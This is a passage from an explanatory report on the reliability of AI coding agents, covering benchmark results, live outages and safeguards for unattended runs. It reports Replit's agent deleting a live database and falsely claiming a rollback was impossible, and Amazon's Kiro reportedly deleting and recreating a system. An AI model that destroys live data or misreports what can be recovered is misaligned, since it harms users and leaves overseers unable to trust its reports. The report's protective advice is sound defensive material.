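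False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation. When one correct submission in ten was rejected, 3.5% to 11.4% of false alarms led to broken code, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 completed 76% of the chains with accurate feedback, 71% with occasional false alarms and 67% with frequent ones, compared with 69% when nobody intervened. With only 100 chains, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Even so, a user who isn't sure about a fault should try to reproduce it before reporting it, especially to an agent that no longer has the original conversation.

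The exact percentages from BOBA-Bench may not carry over to a company's main product. The benchmark covers only Python, and half of its projects had fewer than about 425 lines of code when their first chain began. Larger programs give an agent more to break but often have more tests. Models wrote and checked the descriptions, and no person has reviewed them all. The requests in a chain are also less closely connected than a user's might be, since about a quarter use nothing an earlier request introduced.

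### Failures in live systems

An agent working on a live system can delete data or stop a service before anyone reviews its work. When an agent makes a mistake during a benchmark test, it affects only a copy of the project.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live application's database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

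Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility and wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company's technical changes do not depend on the agent making better decisions. It began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

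The two sides disagree more about the outages at Amazon. In one region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a tool that shows customers their spending went down in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes without oversight. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, and the agent had an operator's permissions and didn't need a second person to approve its changes.

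Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It described the interruption as extremely limited, with no customer enquiries, and called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

Both accounts can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action and wrong permissions can let it carry the action out. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to stress the permissions, but its remedy would make sense on either account.

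A second dispute followed in March, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. Rogelberg (2026) describes a Financial Times report, based on internal documents, that Amazon held a mandatory meeting about outages, some of them linked to AI coding tools. Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly one and that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. In one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented the incident, but checking the advice against the current system might have.

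People also suspect AI of causing failures when the evidence suggests another cause. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. The next day, Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) linked the outage to concerns that engineers can't review AI-written code fast enough or fully understand their systems. On the same day, Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*.

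Three days later, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna gave a fuller explanation, summarised in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). A change that the company began to roll out in July contained a bug. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, until heavier traffic and reduced server capacity triggered the bug. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

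Microsoft ruled out any role for AI before finishing its review, and outsiders can't verify that. But the detailed explanation is plausible without AI, since people have long written bugs that appear only under heavy load. Because AI tools are in use almost everywhere, the timing of an outage is poor evidence that AI caused it.

Surveys have the same difficulty. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a July and August 2026 survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In the survey, 81% said their organisation had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. They also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code went live before engineers fully understood it.

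The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software failures, so it benefits if companies worry about such failures. The respondents also judged whether an incident was linked to AI, and the 81% comes without a comparable figure for incidents in code that people wrote.

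Even if the 81% figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of the risk of a single change. Suppose a company makes 1,000 AI-written changes in six months, each with a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident. The chance of at least one incident is then 1 − (599/600)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 81%. To measure its own risk, a team needs to count incidents per change for both AI-written and human-written changes.

### Setting up an unattended run

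The treasurer should work out which of the twenty requests the others depend on, put those early in the list, and check each result before the agent continues. If the list includes a new way of storing bookings and a monthly report that uses it, someone should make a few bookings and check the stored records before the agent starts on the report.

For the remaining requests, checking after every five is a reasonable compromise. At a failure rate of 4.5%, all five succeed about 79% of the time, so roughly one check in five finds a problem, with only five requests to search for the cause. The harness can also run every accepted test after each request and stop if one fails. In BOBA-Bench, a test run took a median of 16 to 17 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, so most of the cost of this check comes from writing the tests. Once the treasurer has accepted a feature, its tests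 should stay in the project so that the assistant can find them in later conversations.

The agent should work on a copy of the website that has invented members and no password to the live database. The copy also needs email switched off, or a test of the reminder function could send real messages. A person can then publish the finished version. If the agent must have access to the live system, read-only access is enough for most investigations, and it protects the data better than an instruction not to change it. A second person should approve any command that deletes or replaces something.

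Recording each request as a separate commit lets the club undo one without losing the others and makes faults easier to trace. If a feature worked at the start and fails after twenty commits, the command `git bisect` repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, so it needs only four or five tests to find the commit responsible. But undoing a commit does not bring back deleted bookings. The club also needs a database backup that the agent can't reach, and someone should practise restoring it before the run. Lemkin's experience is a good reason not to rely on what the agent says can be recovered.

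When a check fails, the message to the agent should describe what the person did, what happened and what should have happened. For example, the treasurer could write: "I requested court 1 from 8 to 12. Another member has it from 9 to 11. The website accepted my booking and should have refused it." This gives the agent a case it can reproduce, which "the booking page is still wrong" does not. Continuing in the original conversation is usually better if it is still available. The treasurer should not send the next request until they have repeated the same booking and the earlier tests have passed again.
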